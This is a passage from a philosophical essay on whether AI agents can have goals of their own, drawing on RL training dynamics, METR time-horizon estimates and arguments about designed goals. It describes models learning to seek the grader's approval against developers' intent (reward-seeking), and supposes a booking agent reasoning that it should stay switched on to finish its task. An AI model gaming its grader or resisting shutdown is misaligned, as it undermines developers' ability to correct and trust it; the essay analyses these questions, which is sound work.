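If a model practises 100 times on travel sites, looking for a confirmation page can earn a reward every time. If it instead practises 10 times on each of ten different kinds of task, that habit can earn a reward at most 10 times, whereas working out what the grader checks could help in all 100. Varied training therefore has more chances to strengthen the general strategy. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it is very rare at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a way to test such explanations. It gives a mathematical framework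 for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common.

OpenAI chose the grader, but Højmark and colleagues describe siding with the grader against the developers as a clear failure of alignment, meaning that the model does not do what its developers intend. Reward-seeking is therefore not a derived goal, because nobody gave it to the model. Fourie's category of accident does not fit well either, since reward-seeking became stronger with more training and there is a plausible general explanation of why.

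### How long agents keep to a task

Persistence over a few clicks would be a weak basis for attributing goals, but current agents can complete much longer tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it, not by how long the model runs. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts the horizon for software tasks at about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that by November 2026 METR had added tasks that would take people far longer, and that some abilities were still growing exponentially. METR's own account of the update,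 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

Such estimates are rough. The 12-hour estimate had a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that there are few very long tasks, and that researchers often have to guess how long people would need for them. The models are also weaker on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR had models design new tests of AI, and that its researchers found none of the designs useful.

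A programming job that takes a person 12 hours normally includes many wrong turns, so a model that finishes it has probably recovered from several. This recovery shows persistence, and often plasticity too. But a builder can work for a month on somebody else's house without wanting to live there, and in the same way, a model's persistence and plasticity in pursuing a goal do not make the goal its own.

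### Whether a designed goal can be the system's own

Berkich (2018), in *Machine Intentions*, describes sceptics who ask how a mere artefact, however complicated, could ever act of its own accord. One way to turn this doubt into an argument is as follows:

1. People gave the artefact its goal.
2. A goal that people gave to a system belongs to them.
3. A goal that belongs to them cannot also belong to the system.
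4. The artefact therefore has no goal of its own.

Sheepdogs are a counterexample to the third step. Shepherds bred them for herding over many generations and also trained each dog. The herding serves the shepherd's purpose, but a young collie that rounds up children in a garden is not doing so for any shepherd. Its tendency to herd came from human purposes but is now its own.

Jaeger could reply that breeders only redirected an animal that already had goals because it was alive. That is fair, since the breeding example cannot prove that something lifeless could have a goal of its own. But the objection to artificial systems would then be that they are lifeless, rather than that they are designed. If somebody built a living cell from chemicals, as Alice did in Nguyen's example, it would have intrinsic goals under Jaeger's own theory, even though somebody made it.

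Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat outside control of goals as a feature of present machines rather than of machines as such. They describe agency by seven capacities, including representing the surroundings, planning, learning from mistakes and working without outside control. A sponge larva that swims towards light and a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room both have some of these capacities. People still set most of the final goals of AI systems, while the systems choose the steps towards them, but Chai and Railton see nothing in the idea of agency that requires this division.

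Whether a goal is the booking agent's own depends on the goal. Booking a Friday seat is the traveller's goal, and the agent will drop it as soon as the traveller asks for Saturday. A tendency to seek the grader's approval would persist across both requests, even if the developer regretted it. If the agent has any goal of its own here, seeking approval is a better candidate than booking the seat.

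### Goals without a wish to survive

Jaeger also argues that machines have no drive to preserve themselves, and that natural agency requires one. He admits that organisms do not always aim at survival, but explains most self-sacrifice by its benefit to relatives, and suicide by the peculiar nature of the human condition. These exceptions weaken his argument more than he allows. A novelist who refuses treatment that would cloud her mind, and wants only to finish her book before she dies, has a goal even if she does not care about living any longer than it takes to finish.

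Jaeger can say that the novelist's body maintains itself whatever she wants, and that this makes her an agent. On this view, a system must be the kind of thing that sustains itself to have goals, but it need not care about its survival. The requirement that it sustain itself depends on the organisational account, which establishes at most that self-maintenance is one source of goals.

The booking agent may not be indifferent to shutdown either. By Fourie's hypothetical necessity, it cannot buy a ticket on Monday if somebody switches it off on Sunday, so an agent that planned far enough ahead could have reason to stay on. It would seek to survive in order to book a flight, which reverses the order Jaeger sees in organisms, since he thinks they seek food because they have to survive.

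McShea's logical being fits the same pattern. It stands still in front of the bear because it wants nothing at all, not because it lacks the particular desire to survive. If it wanted only to count the trees in the wood, it would have a reason to get out of the way, since it couldn't count them if the bear killed it.

### Interests and moral status

A machine with goals of its own may still not deserve moral concern. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that attributing agency to a system does not imply that it has experiences, welfare or moral patienthood, the status of a being whose interests count for their own sake. They use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy while people set its objectives and limits. On Butlin's account, agency does not require emotion, so a reinforcement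 learner could have goals without feeling anything. Jaeger holds that algorithms cannot become conscious and that people should treat them as tools.

The booking agent can fail to reach its goal, but that failure is bad for the agent only if it has interests. Jonas traced an animal's interests to its need to keep itself alive, and on that view an agent that loses nothing by failing has no interests. Others base interests on the capacity to suffer or enjoy, and the agent's success at finding flights does not show whether it has that capacity.
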